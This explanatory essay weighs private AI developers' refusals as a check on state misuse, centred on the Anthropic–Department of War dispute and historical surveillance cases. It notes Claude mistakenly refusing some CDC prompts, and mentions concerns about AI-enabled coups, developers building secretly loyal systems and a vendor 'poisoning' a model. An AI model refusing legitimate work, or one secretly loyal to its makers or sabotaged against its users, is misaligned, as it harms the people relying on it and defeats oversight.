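# Private AI developers as a check on government misuse, and what state control would remove

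## What a developer can refuse, and what state control means

A developer refusal is a company's decision not to build, sell or keep supplying a technology for a use that a government wants. Governments rely on private firms for phones, cloud storage, data analysis and, more recently, large language models. These models are AI systems that learn patterns from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software or carry out tasks with little supervision. Most sales of these technologies to governments cause no trouble, but in a few cases the company refused, and critics answered that a private business had claimed a veto over the state.

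### Four kinds of refusal

A company can refuse to build something new. In February 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would remove the limits on passcode guesses from an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple refused and contested the order. The FBI then got into the phone with outside help, and the Justice Department dropped the case before the court ruled on Apple's objections.

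A developer can also refuse to sell, or decline to renew a contract. Google was helping the US Department of Defense (the Department, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) analyze drone footage with machine learning under Project Maven. Thousands of employees protested, and in June 2018 the company told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

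Withdrawing a service that a customer already depends on is a more abrupt step. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store phone calls collected through broad surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defense ministry. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which reproduces parts of the Guardian's reporting, identifies the customer as Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit.

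Finally, a developer can train or configure a product to refuse a task no matter who asks. Anthropic, the US company that develops the language model Claude, has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling. Nobody at the company has to decide when a request arrives. But the product can also refuse customers by mistake. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

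In its own dispute with the Department, Anthropic mainly refused to sell on the buyer's terms, though how it trains Claude also became part of the argument. In fall 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let the government use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two limits, its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. This formal finding lets an agency exclude a supplier from certain systems on national security grounds.

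The district court in California held the government's measures unlawful in August, but a month later the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel exclusion under a different statute, by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Where a limit can sit

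The lightest way to limit how a product is used is by contract, usually through a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. Anthropic's policy for the Department was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always kept the two limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Department used the model. A supplier in that position has to trust the customer to comply and may never learn of a breach.

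A supplier that runs its product on machines it operates may also be able to enforce limits by monitoring for forbidden uses, blocking them as they happen or closing the account. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has much more limited safeguards. A monitor records a risk score for prompts, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

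Running the servers does not guarantee that a company can see what happens on them, either. Microsoft could turn off the Israeli unit's subscriptions because the services ran on Microsoft's cloud. But Smith wrote that the company did not open the customer's content during its review because its privacy commitments did not allow it. Reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, and Smith credited the Guardian's sources with information the company could not get itself.

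The third place a developer can set limits is in the product itself. Besides blocking particular tasks, Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles that includes weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. Limits trained into a model still work when it runs on a customer's systems, even where the supplier can't see how it is used. They are also imprecise, because the model can judge a request only by its wording and whatever context it has, and a public health agency's question about a pathogen may look much like a dangerous one.

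Judges have disagreed about which of these places mattered in the Anthropic case. The district court treated the two limits only as contract terms. It took as undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model running on the Department's systems. The appeals court majority saw less separation between the contract and the product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

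Timing explains some of this difference. A deployed model is static, but Anthropic trains each new model before handing it over, so a replacement could in principle carry a restriction that its predecessor lacked. The two rulings still partly conflict, because the district court accepted that Anthropic could not enforce its policy by technical means, while the appeals court thought it could.

### What counts as state misuse

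State misuse means unlawful or abusive surveillance, repression or force by a government. Some cases are easy to classify, such as wiretapping without legal authority or tracking people because they oppose the party in power. The definition also includes uses that are lawful only because the law is out of date, but this part is contested.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an example in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little on its own, and the labor of combining them long limited what an agency could learn in practice. A capable AI system can automatically combine them into a picture of a person's life, and can do so for very large numbers of people. Amodei claims that where such surveillance is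 legal, it is legal only because legislators have not caught up with AI.

The government drew the line at legality. Hegseth demanded access to Claude for "every LAWFUL purpose", which would permit any use that Congress has left open. The wider definition is harder to apply, because somebody has to judge that a law is out of date, and people who dislike a law are often quick to call it obsolete. It is still worth keeping, because the hardest disputes concern uses that Congress has left open, and a definition limited to illegal uses would settle them in the Department's favor before anyone had argued the point. Calling a use "misuse" in this sense does not decide whether a company, a court or a legislature should stop it.

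Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is largely about reliability rather than misuse. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current AI systems are not dependable enough to run them. This is partly a manufacturer's objection to an unsafe use of its product, and someone could accept it without thinking that companies should police the state. The surveillance limit is harder to read that way. Anthropic told the Department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but Amodei's main objection was that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values even when the system works well.

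### Five forms of state control

State control means any arrangement in which a government, rather than the developer, decides how to build or use an AI system. The forms below are listed from weakest to strongest, by how much of that decision passes to the government.

Purchasing conditions are the weakest form of state control. The government acts as a customer and states what it will buy. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth instructed the Department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A developer can decline the condition and lose the sale. Neither side of the Anthropic dispute denies that the Department can choose its suppliers. Amodei called the choice of contractors "the Department's prerogative", and the district court said that the Department may pick whichever AI vendor it likes. The dispute was over what the government may do to a supplier beyond not buying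 from it. Hegseth's February 27 announcement went much further than a purchasing condition, since it barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

Licensing, or review before release, gives the government a say over products it doesn't plan to buy. In most countries, for example, a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. The Coffman Chronicle's *Trump Administration Lifts Anthropic AI Restrictions After New Security Safeguard*, a newsletter item that relays WIRED's reporting and Anthropic's statements, describes a looser example from AI, an export-control directive of June 12, 2026, that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Claude models. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls by June 30, after Anthropic added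 a safeguard against the behavior that had raised concern. The directive was closer to a recall than to a license, because users already had access when it arrived, but it let the government decide when access could resume.

Compulsion is a legal order that makes a company do what it has refused to do, such as the order against Apple. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth warned Anthropic that the Department might invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the two limits. The Act is a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. A company under compulsion stays private and keeps its other customers, but it no longer makes the decision that the order covers.

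In a state-led project, the government sets the goal, pays for the work and controls the result, while firms work as contractors. The usual historical model is the Manhattan Project. The US Army ran this wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, and the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. A firm may be able to turn down the contract, but once it accepts, it has little say over what the government does with the finished product.

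In the most extreme form of state control, the government owns the developer and employs the people who train its systems. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, developed the Falcon family of language models in roughly this way. There is no private company to refuse the government's requests, so any refusal has to come from officials or staff.

The ranking is rough. Strength here means how far the government's authority reaches into a developer's decisions, not how many developers it affects. A licensing system could affect every developer in a country, while a compulsion order may bind one company over one product. A government can also use several forms together.

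### Three views, and what divides them

One view is that developer refusals are a useful check on the state. A government that needs a company's cooperation has to persuade it, find a replacement or go to court, and any of these may slow an abuse or bring it into the open. Amodei's public position is more modest. He wrote that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and presented the two limits as narrow exceptions.

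The opposing view is that elected governments should decide. Hegseth wrote bluntly that the fate of the armed forces belongs to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer made a more measured case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank where he is a senior fellow. He had also filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical systems selling to the military and keeping control over lawful uses of what it has sold. Someone can therefore hold this view and still defend Google's right to withdraw from Project Maven.

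A third group wants law to bind both the company and the state. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, an essay in a student series, David Gantt (2026) calls contractual limits "undemocratic in origin, brittle in practice" and worries that they will take the place of legislation. Gantt fears government abuse, as the first group does, and shares the second group's complaint that nobody elected the companies.

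Part of this disagreement is about legitimacy, which no case study will settle. But much of it is about whether refusals work, and the record can help answer that. If the state can compel a company to do what it refused, a refusal may only delay the state. If the state can punish the company instead, perhaps only firms that can survive the loss will refuse. The government can also replace a supplier that refuses with a willing one or with its own staff. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives in February that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If that is generally true, a refusal changes little except who does the work. The effect of a refusal also depends on whether the company can see misuse and stop it, since a supplier that can't see how its product is used may keep serving the purpose it has forbidden.

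## The case for private refusal as a check on the state

People who defend developer refusals usually begin by pointing out that governments have long needed soldiers, clerks, analysts and technicians to spy on a country or police it, and that some of these people may refuse. When AI systems take over that work, fewer people can refuse, and the company that supplies the systems may be one of the last outsiders whose consent the government needs.

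### Why governments need cooperation

In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, the political scientist Gene Sharp (1990) traced a ruler's power to six sources: authority, the number of people who obey, the skills of those people, habits and beliefs that encourage obedience, material resources, and the means to punish. Rulers draw all of these from the society they govern. Even punishment depends on police and soldiers who agree to inflict it. If enough people withhold their help for long enough, the ruler's orders stop having any effect.

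Sharp added that rulers need more help as their control becomes more extensive and detailed. A government can jail a few opponents with a few loyal officers, but to learn what every citizen thinks, it needs many informers and file clerks, each of whom could refuse.

Individuals acting separately rarely achieve much, since the state can deal with them one at a time. Sharp gave more importance to "loci of power", institutions that can act independently of the ruler, such as religious bodies, occupational groups, towns and economic groups. He associated political freedom with societies where many such bodies hold power, and tyranny with societies where the state has broken or absorbed them. A company that can refuse a defense ministry resembles one of these bodies, but only loosely, because Sharp was writing mainly about populations resisting oppressive governments, not contractors bargaining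 over terms with elected ones.

Sharp also holds that noncooperation succeeds only if it is widespread and continues despite punishment. How far it thwarts the ruler depends on how many people disobey, how many institutions join them, and how much the ruler needs those people and institutions. A single company adds almost nothing to the first two, so anyone who uses Sharp to defend a developer's refusal has to show that the government badly needs that company.

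### When AI replaces the people who might refuse

Amodei applies the argument to AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that autocrats can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will allow, and that AI would remove that limit. He fears that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Human soldiers have sometimes refused, as in August 1991, when Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

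*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy. Political or military leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Senior officials could also gain exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking and strategic planning. Either way, they would need less support from the officers and officials that past coups relied on. The report recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would also mean that more than one outside party could object.

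AI can also remove the need for cooperation in surveillance, even when no one is attempting a coup. *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance*, from the foreign policy think tank CEPA, points out that linguists and analysts are scarce, so intelligence agencies have to choose whom to listen to. Amodei's warning about purchased data rests on the same scarcity. He also imagines a government recording every conversation in public places, which he thinks would probably be constitutional in the United States. AI could transcribe the recordings and estimate the loyalties of most citizens, and the government would not have to persuade thousands of analysts to help.

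A government that replaces its analysts with a language model no longer needs thousands of people to cooperate, but it does need a contract with the model's developer. Few companies can build the most capable models, and a government that wants to stay current needs new ones regularly. The developer can therefore object when it first sells the system and again when the government wants the next version. Courts and legislators may be in a worse position to object, because they often learn of a secret program years after it starts.

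A supplier's limit may also be more reliable than a customer's promise. OpenAI, a rival developer, was relying on the Department's existing rules about autonomous weapons. On a Lawfare podcast recorded on March 2, 2026, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein suggested that OpenAI might sincerely believe those rules protected it, while the Department was content because it could change them.

But relying on a few suppliers also makes the check fragile. A government can't easily threaten every soldier at once, but an official can pressure all of an AI company's executives in one meeting. Those executives also decide in advance about a whole category of use, whereas a soldier sees the specific order he is given. If the executives give in, the government gets everything it wanted from that supplier.

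Amodei supports other checks besides company refusal, including legislation against AI-powered abuses or even a constitutional amendment, and suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee the most powerful systems. He also lists AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to gain power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar share that worry and warn that a developer's leaders could build systems that are secretly loyal to them. The case for refusal is therefore most defensible when refusal is presented as a way to gain time. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a blog post that sides with the company, says Americans should at least have "a chance to think over" AI-enabled mass surveillance before the government demands it.

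### How a company can strengthen other checks

*Surveillance Intermediaries*, Rozenshtein's 2018 article in the Stanford Law Review, set out a theory of corporate resistance years before the Anthropic dispute. It examined companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook that stand between the government and people's data. Earlier scholars had mostly expected these companies to make surveillance easier, because a government can control a few large firms more readily than many users and small providers. Rozenshtein thought this view was incomplete, since large firms also have the money and motive to resist.

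Rozenshtein describes three techniques companies can use to resist government surveillance. A company can insist on legal procedure, giving only the help the law requires and going to court to contest orders it thinks are unlawful. It can design its products to make surveillance harder, for instance by encrypting a phone so that even the manufacturer can't read what is on it. Rozenshtein calls this "technological unilateralism". Or it can try to turn legislators and the public against a surveillance practice.

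These techniques can help other parts of government supervise the agencies that conduct surveillance. People under surveillance usually don't know about it, so they can't challenge it in court. The company that receives the order can object, and a judge who might have heard only from the government then also hears from an opponent. A public campaign gives members of Congress a reason to ask questions. Rozenshtein also expects effects inside the executive branch, where agencies responsible for trade and foreign relations have their own reasons to want restraint. An official trying to sell American technology abroad, for example, does not want foreign customers to think that buying it exposes them to American spies.

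On this account, a company with poor judgment about surveillance can still be a useful check, because its resistance brings in others whose job is to make that judgment. It also gives a reason to criticize some refusals. *Surveillance Intermediaries* argues that companies improve democratic control when they mobilize public opinion and strengthen the other branches, but undermine it when their design choices stop the government from using its lawful powers.

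Anthropic's two limits can fall on either side of this line, depending on whether the company writes them into a contract or trains them into Claude. A contract term that the company defends in public leaves room for Congress to respond with legislation. A trained limit could still block a practice after Congress had considered and allowed it, so it would be harder to defend on Rozenshtein's terms.

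The theory also fits AI developers less well than data companies. Apple and Google hold information about their own customers, who may leave if they think the company hands it over too easily. An AI developer often supplies tools for analyzing data the government already has, and the people in that data may never have been the developer's customers. The developer therefore has less business to lose by cooperating, so the case for expecting it to refuse depends more on its employees, its reputation and its leaders' convictions.

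### What a refusal can achieve without stopping a program

*Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review that responds to Rozenshtein, describes several cases in which a company's resistance had some effect. In 2013 Microsoft refused to comply with a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland, which investigators wanted for a narcotics case. It argued that American warrants did not cover data stored abroad, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court took the case, but before it ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, which allows American warrants to cover data that US companies store in other countries.

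The government therefore got the power it wanted, after a delay of more than four years. During that time, the courts tested its legal theory in public and the legislature voted on the question. This is close to what Rozenshtein hoped for, though it would count as a failure if a refusal were judged by whether the company won. The delay also left investigators without evidence they wanted, and companies that hold data can slow the search for a murderer or a missing child.

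A company's resistance sometimes changes how officials behave. Microsoft sued over gag orders, which forbid a company to tell customers that the government has asked for their data. In October 2017, while that suit was pending, the government adopted strict guidelines on when its lawyers could seek such orders. A company can also narrow a demand. In 2006 Google refused a subpoena for data on millions of users' searches, which the government wanted as evidence to defend an online child protection law. Google eventually had to hand over only some of the records. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had complied with similar subpoenas without objecting, so Google's resistance protected only its own users.

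Publicity is the least dependable of these benefits, because the law may forbid the company to speak. In 2007 and 2008, Yahoo fought a surveillance order before the secret courts that oversee foreign intelligence gathering, and lost. The public did not learn that Yahoo was the company involved until 2013. The challenge forced judges to examine the government's powers, but for five years it could not influence voters, customers or most legislators the way a public fight would.

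### The record of cooperation

Companies have often failed to resist, and Project SHAMROCK is the longest-running American example. From 1945 to 1975, the telegraph companies Western Union, RCA and ITT gave US intelligence agencies copies of international telegrams without warrants. The companies had misgivings at the start, and their executives sought assurances that the government would not prosecute them. Defense Secretary James Forrestal gave such assurances in 1947, and the companies kept cooperating. The Senate's Church Committee estimated that in the program's last years, the National Security Agency (NSA) was selecting about 150,000 messages a month for its analysts.

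The companies were in the position that defenders of refusal describe. The government depended on them, only a few firms had what it needed, and any one of them could have refused at any point in thirty years. Yet SHAMROCK ended only as the Church Committee investigated the intelligence agencies, because of legislators and chance disclosures rather than a company's refusal. Doss's *Time for a New Tech-Centric Church-Pike* describes the outcome of that period as a major restructuring of congressional oversight after scandals and accidental revelations.

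Telephone companies behaved in much the same way after the attacks of September 11, 2001. That October, the NSA began a surveillance program that lacked a clear legal basis. AT&T joined within days, according to leaked documents cited in *Cooperation or Resistance?*, and was described in them as "highly collaborative". An AT&T engineer revealed that the company had built a room at one of its facilities to copy internet traffic for the agency. Some government officials, by contrast, resisted parts of the program from inside. Western Union also resumed informal cooperation with the government after 2001, despite the earlier exposure of SHAMROCK.

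Qwest, a Denver telephone company, was the reported exception. In 2006 USA Today reported that it had turned down the NSA's request for customers' call records because the agency would not seek approval from the foreign intelligence court. The refusal left a gap in the agency's collection but did not stop the program or make it public at the time. Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed while defending himself against insider trading charges that the government had retaliated by withholding contracts. A jury convicted him, and no court has found that the retaliation happened.

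In 2008 Congress authorized the warrantless surveillance and gave the companies that had taken part full retroactive immunity. The immunity ended customers' lawsuits and the chance that a court would rule on what the companies had done. It also gave a general counsel facing the next request reason to think that Congress might forgive unlawful cooperation, while nobody would compensate the company for contracts it lost by refusing.

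Ordinary requests for data are harder to interpret. In the first half of 2017, Facebook received 32,716 requests from US law enforcement and Google received 16,823, and each produced at least some information in about 80 percent of cases. Refusal is therefore unusual in daily practice, but these figures can't show how often a company gave in when it should have resisted. More than four fifths of the requests to Facebook were search warrants and subpoenas, which a company generally has to obey if they are valid. The rate also counts partial disclosure as compliance, so a company that examined every request carefully and narrowed many of them could have the same rate as one that hardly read them.

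Some surveillance also involves no request that a company could refuse. *Restoring Trust between U.S. Companies and Their Government on Surveillance Issues*, a paper from the Washington think tank Third Way, describes how technology companies handed over data under legal orders, then learned from the press that the government had been getting huge amounts of their data without authorization. One employee complained that "the back door makes a mockery of the front door". An AI developer similarly has no chance to refuse if somebody copies its model.

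### How defenders answer

Defenders can reply that secrecy explains much of this record. The telegraph and telephone companies could cooperate without consequence as long as their customers didn't know. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the role of technology companies in surveillance, and American firms lost foreign business. They began to advertise their commitment to privacy and went to court more often. AI developers now publish usage policies, so their customers and employees can object if a company breaks its own policy. This is a real difference from 1945, although the terms that matter most for state misuse may be in government contracts that the public never sees.

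But publicity gave companies uneven incentives, and they seem to resist most readily where it suits their business. Google refused the 2006 subpoena days before it launched a censored search engine in China, and commentators suspected it wanted to improve its reputation at home. Microsoft could easily follow the rule it asked for in the Irish case because its cloud kept most data near the customer. Facebook and Google constantly moved data around the world and would have found it much harder to follow. In 2017, when privacy was supposedly a selling point, internet providers persuaded Congress to remove some of their privacy obligations, with support from Facebook, Google, Twitter and Amazon.

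Some critics make a similar complaint about Anthropic. According to The Decoder's coverage of Amodei's essay, they point to the company's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data analysis firm that helps US immigration authorities track migrants. Anthropic may be sincere about its two limits and still earn money from government work that others would refuse. But this objection is stronger against treating the company as a moral authority than against the refusal itself, because it is better for a supplier with mixed motives to refuse an abusive use than for nobody to refuse it.

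Another reply is that a check doesn't have to work every time to be worth having. Qwest's refusal limited a program but couldn't end it. Legislators can miss an abuse for thirty years, as they did with SHAMROCK, and a system with several unreliable checks may catch more than one with fewer. This works best if suppliers decide independently. A government that can frighten or reward the whole industry at once faces something closer to a single check.

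Some people who once ran the agencies that wanted such tools have also supported Anthropic's refusal. On October 20, 2026, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the company's case. Foretek (2026) reported in Law360 that the filings claimed Anthropic's position strengthens the government's global advantage in AI and conforms with Catholic teaching. The filers were advocates who wanted a particular ruling, and Panetta's experience does not prove the strategic claim. But his support makes it harder to dismiss the refusal as hostility to the military.

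The hardest problem for defenders of private refusal is that governments tend to reach for exceptional powers after an attack or during a war, when the public is frightened and least likely to back a company that refuses. Rozenshtein expected that if a telephone company had defied the government after September 11 as openly as Apple did in 2016, the result would have been "congressional denunciations, consumer boycotts, and a hasty surrender". He warned that even in calmer times, companies have idiosyncratic views about surveillance, and the market does not reliably push them toward what the public wants. *Cooperation or Resistance?* quotes his conclusion that "we shouldn't rely on surveillance intermediaries to cure any democratic deficits" in surveillance policy.

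## The case that elected governments should decide

Rozenshtein warned against relying on companies to repair democratic oversight, and some people conclude that companies shouldn't try. They think an elected government should decide how to use the technology it buys, and that a supplier who dislikes the decision can stay out of the market. Their arguments are based on legitimacy, the needs of military planning and the danger of overly powerful firms. These arguments can lead to different remedies. For instance, if a supplier is unreliable, the government has a reason to buy from another one, but if a company could overpower the state, the state might have a reason to take control of it.

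### Who answers to voters

An elected government can lose office, the legislature controls its budget, and courts can strike down its orders, while a chief executive answers to a board and to investors. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) argues that elected leaders should decide how to use military force because they bear the moral and political responsibility for it. The US military has long bought radar, jet engines and other new technology from private industry, and according to the piece, none of those purchases gave the companies a veto.

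The Department's public position is that obeying the law is the government's job and that vendors don't need to write legal limits into their code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. The Department has not claimed a right to spy on Americans illegally. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told Pirate Wires that the military already works under all kinds of restrictions, policies and safety tests.

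The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which backed the government in the D.C. Circuit, puts more weight on the company's own choices. Leigh Ann O'Neill (2026), its chief legal affairs officer, argued in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that nobody forced Anthropic into defense work. She said a company that sells to the military and markets itself as indispensable can't then decide when the country may use its technology.

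Amy Zegart, a foreign policy scholar at the Hoover Institution, also sided with the government. She questioned whether a company "elected by nobody", with its own values and with investors and customers around the world, should set conditions on protecting American lives. She conceded that the democratic system often works slowly and poorly, but thought that was no reason to bypass it. The economist David Henderson quotes her and disagrees in *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*

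Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, argued that even a simple-sounding restriction requires someone to define its terms. A ban on autonomous weapons with an exception for defensive ones, for example, depends on what "autonomous" and "defensive" mean. Luckey asked whether it is defensive to protect an asset during an attack, or to park a carrier group off the coast of a country that considers the United States hostile. Whoever answers such questions is making military policy. Luckey sells to the Pentagon and has an interest in its goodwill, but Ben Thompson, an independent technology analyst, quotes the argument with approval in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Thompson asks what standard could decide what is allowed, if not laws passed by an elected Congress.

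Luckey is right that a vague limit in a contract can give a company a continuing say in military decisions. This is a better argument than the complaint that nobody elected Amodei, since nobody elects any supplier. But "all lawful uses" needs interpreting too, and a contract can define its terms in advance, so his point is partly a reason to draft limits carefully.

Voters may also want limits that their government rejects. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans who wanted AI companies to limit the military's use of their products outnumbered those who would let the military use them without restriction by almost two to one. A poll can't authorize a company to make policy the way an election authorizes a president, but this one weakens the claim that a company defies the public whenever it defies the Department.

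### Planning around a supplier that may object

A government may find it hard to plan around a limit even when it has good reasons to accept it. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports Michael's account of the negotiations, which he gave on a podcast. He asked Anthropic to imagine that the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A human operator might not be able to tell what to shoot at, while an automatic response in space would put few people at risk. By his account, Anthropic offered an exception for that case, and another when he raised a swarm of drones. He decided that exceptions would not work because he could not predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years. The Department then began insisting that all lawful uses be allowed.

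The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) explains the same demand by pointing to Ukraine, where autonomous systems already detect and strike targets, sometimes without meaningful human oversight. According to the paper, these systems hit targets three to four times as often, with fewer casualties. If an enemy fields such weapons, a commander may need to respond in ways that nobody foresaw when the contract was signed.

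Michael also feared that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military, according to Fortune (2026). In AFPI's version of the argument, Thayer writes that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor has no intention of sabotage. A commander who isn't sure that a system will work has to prepare a substitute or avoid relying on it, even if the supplier never objects. In September two of the three appeals judges accepted a version of this reasoning, MeriTalk reported.

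This argument is persuasive about procurement in general, but weaker as a description of how Anthropic behaved. Anthropic disputes parts of Michael's account and says it has never objected to a particular military operation. The main evidence against that claim is a Semafor report, quoted by Thompson, about the US raid that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic official discussed the raid with a Palantir executive, who gathered that Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon. Wiblin adds that the contract did not let Anthropic cut off the military suddenly, and that the government accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI soon afterwards.

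The Department still used Claude in the war on Iran after announcing that it would phase the model out within six months, and Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) reports that this use did not violate Anthropic's terms. Michael said there would be exceptions to the deadline if removing Claude put an operation at risk. Officials may have trusted the model more than they said, or they may just have had nothing ready to replace it. The second explanation supports the Department's worry about dependence.

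Commanders also need tools that work, which partly supports Anthropic's position, since its objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. The two sides disagreed about who should judge reliability. A buyer with its own test ranges may know more about a weapon, but the developer may know more about how the model fails.

### A company strong enough to refuse a state

A company's refusal restrains a government only if the government badly needs that company. But the more a state depends on a company, the more power the company's leaders have, and the public can't vote them out. People who worry about concentrated power can therefore see an effective private check as a danger too.

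Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave this argument its best-known form in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI companies to approach superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, within a few years. Such systems could design new weapons and make existing arsenals obsolete. He thought that if private companies controlled these systems, a single chief executive might be able to overthrow the US government, and would not need the company's employees to do it, because AI would have replaced most of them.

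Aschenbrenner compares this to private ownership of nuclear weapons. The US military already has enough force to seize power, and the country restrains it through a constitution, courts, a legislature and norms such as generals refusing illegal orders, rather than by giving private companies their own arsenals. These institutions and norms have lasted for centuries, while the governance structures that AI companies designed for themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested". He concludes that superintelligence needs "a sane chain of command", which only a government can provide.

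Aschenbrenner's project need not mean full nationalization. AI companies might work with the Department of Defense much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. Private firms could later develop civilian products, as Boeing did when it drew on its military bomber work to build the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner also wants Congress involved, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. He notes that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project.

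He also favors state involvement because he doubts that any private company could stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing its models. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab. If so, the labs need help from the state. But a government could guard a data center and vet its staff without deciding how everyone may use the model, so the security argument alone doesn't settle who should control use.

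Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction and admits he isn't confident a government project would be competent. His political forecast has not come true so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that the labs have not merged and Congress has not provided trillions, though some of the forecast's deadlines run to 2027 or later. The fear of private power could still be right, but nobody can yet point to a working state project as the safer alternative.

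Aschenbrenner trusts the state partly because generals can refuse illegal orders, yet he expects AI to make a company's employees unnecessary. If AI also replaced soldiers and officials, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned it could, a government project would lose one of the restraints that made it look safer than a company. It would then need a new restraint, such as requiring approval from several officials for certain uses, or building systems that refuse unlawful commands.

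Thompson makes a blunter argument from power. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson writes, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military, and no government will tolerate one that insists on its independence. In Thompson's view, Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. In November, AFPI similarly cited Anthropic's statements about the threats from advanced AI when it urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, as Foretek (2026) reported in Law360.

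Wiblin agrees that AI's power may justify government intervention, but he doubts that concern about this power explains what the government did. A government worried about private companies with the equivalent of nuclear weapons would presumably propose legislation for the whole industry. Instead, the government punished one company over contract terms and kept buying from its rivals. Wiblin also accuses Thompson of inferring what people should accept from what powerful states tend to do. Thompson says he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed, but his argument gives a company a reason to fear the state without showing that the state is right.

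### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, is the hardest case for defenders of private refusal. They usually imagine a company stopping an abuse, but here the customer was Ukraine, which was defending itself against invasion. After Russia's full-scale attack in February 2022, Ukrainian forces came to rely on Starlink to communicate, fly drones and aim artillery.

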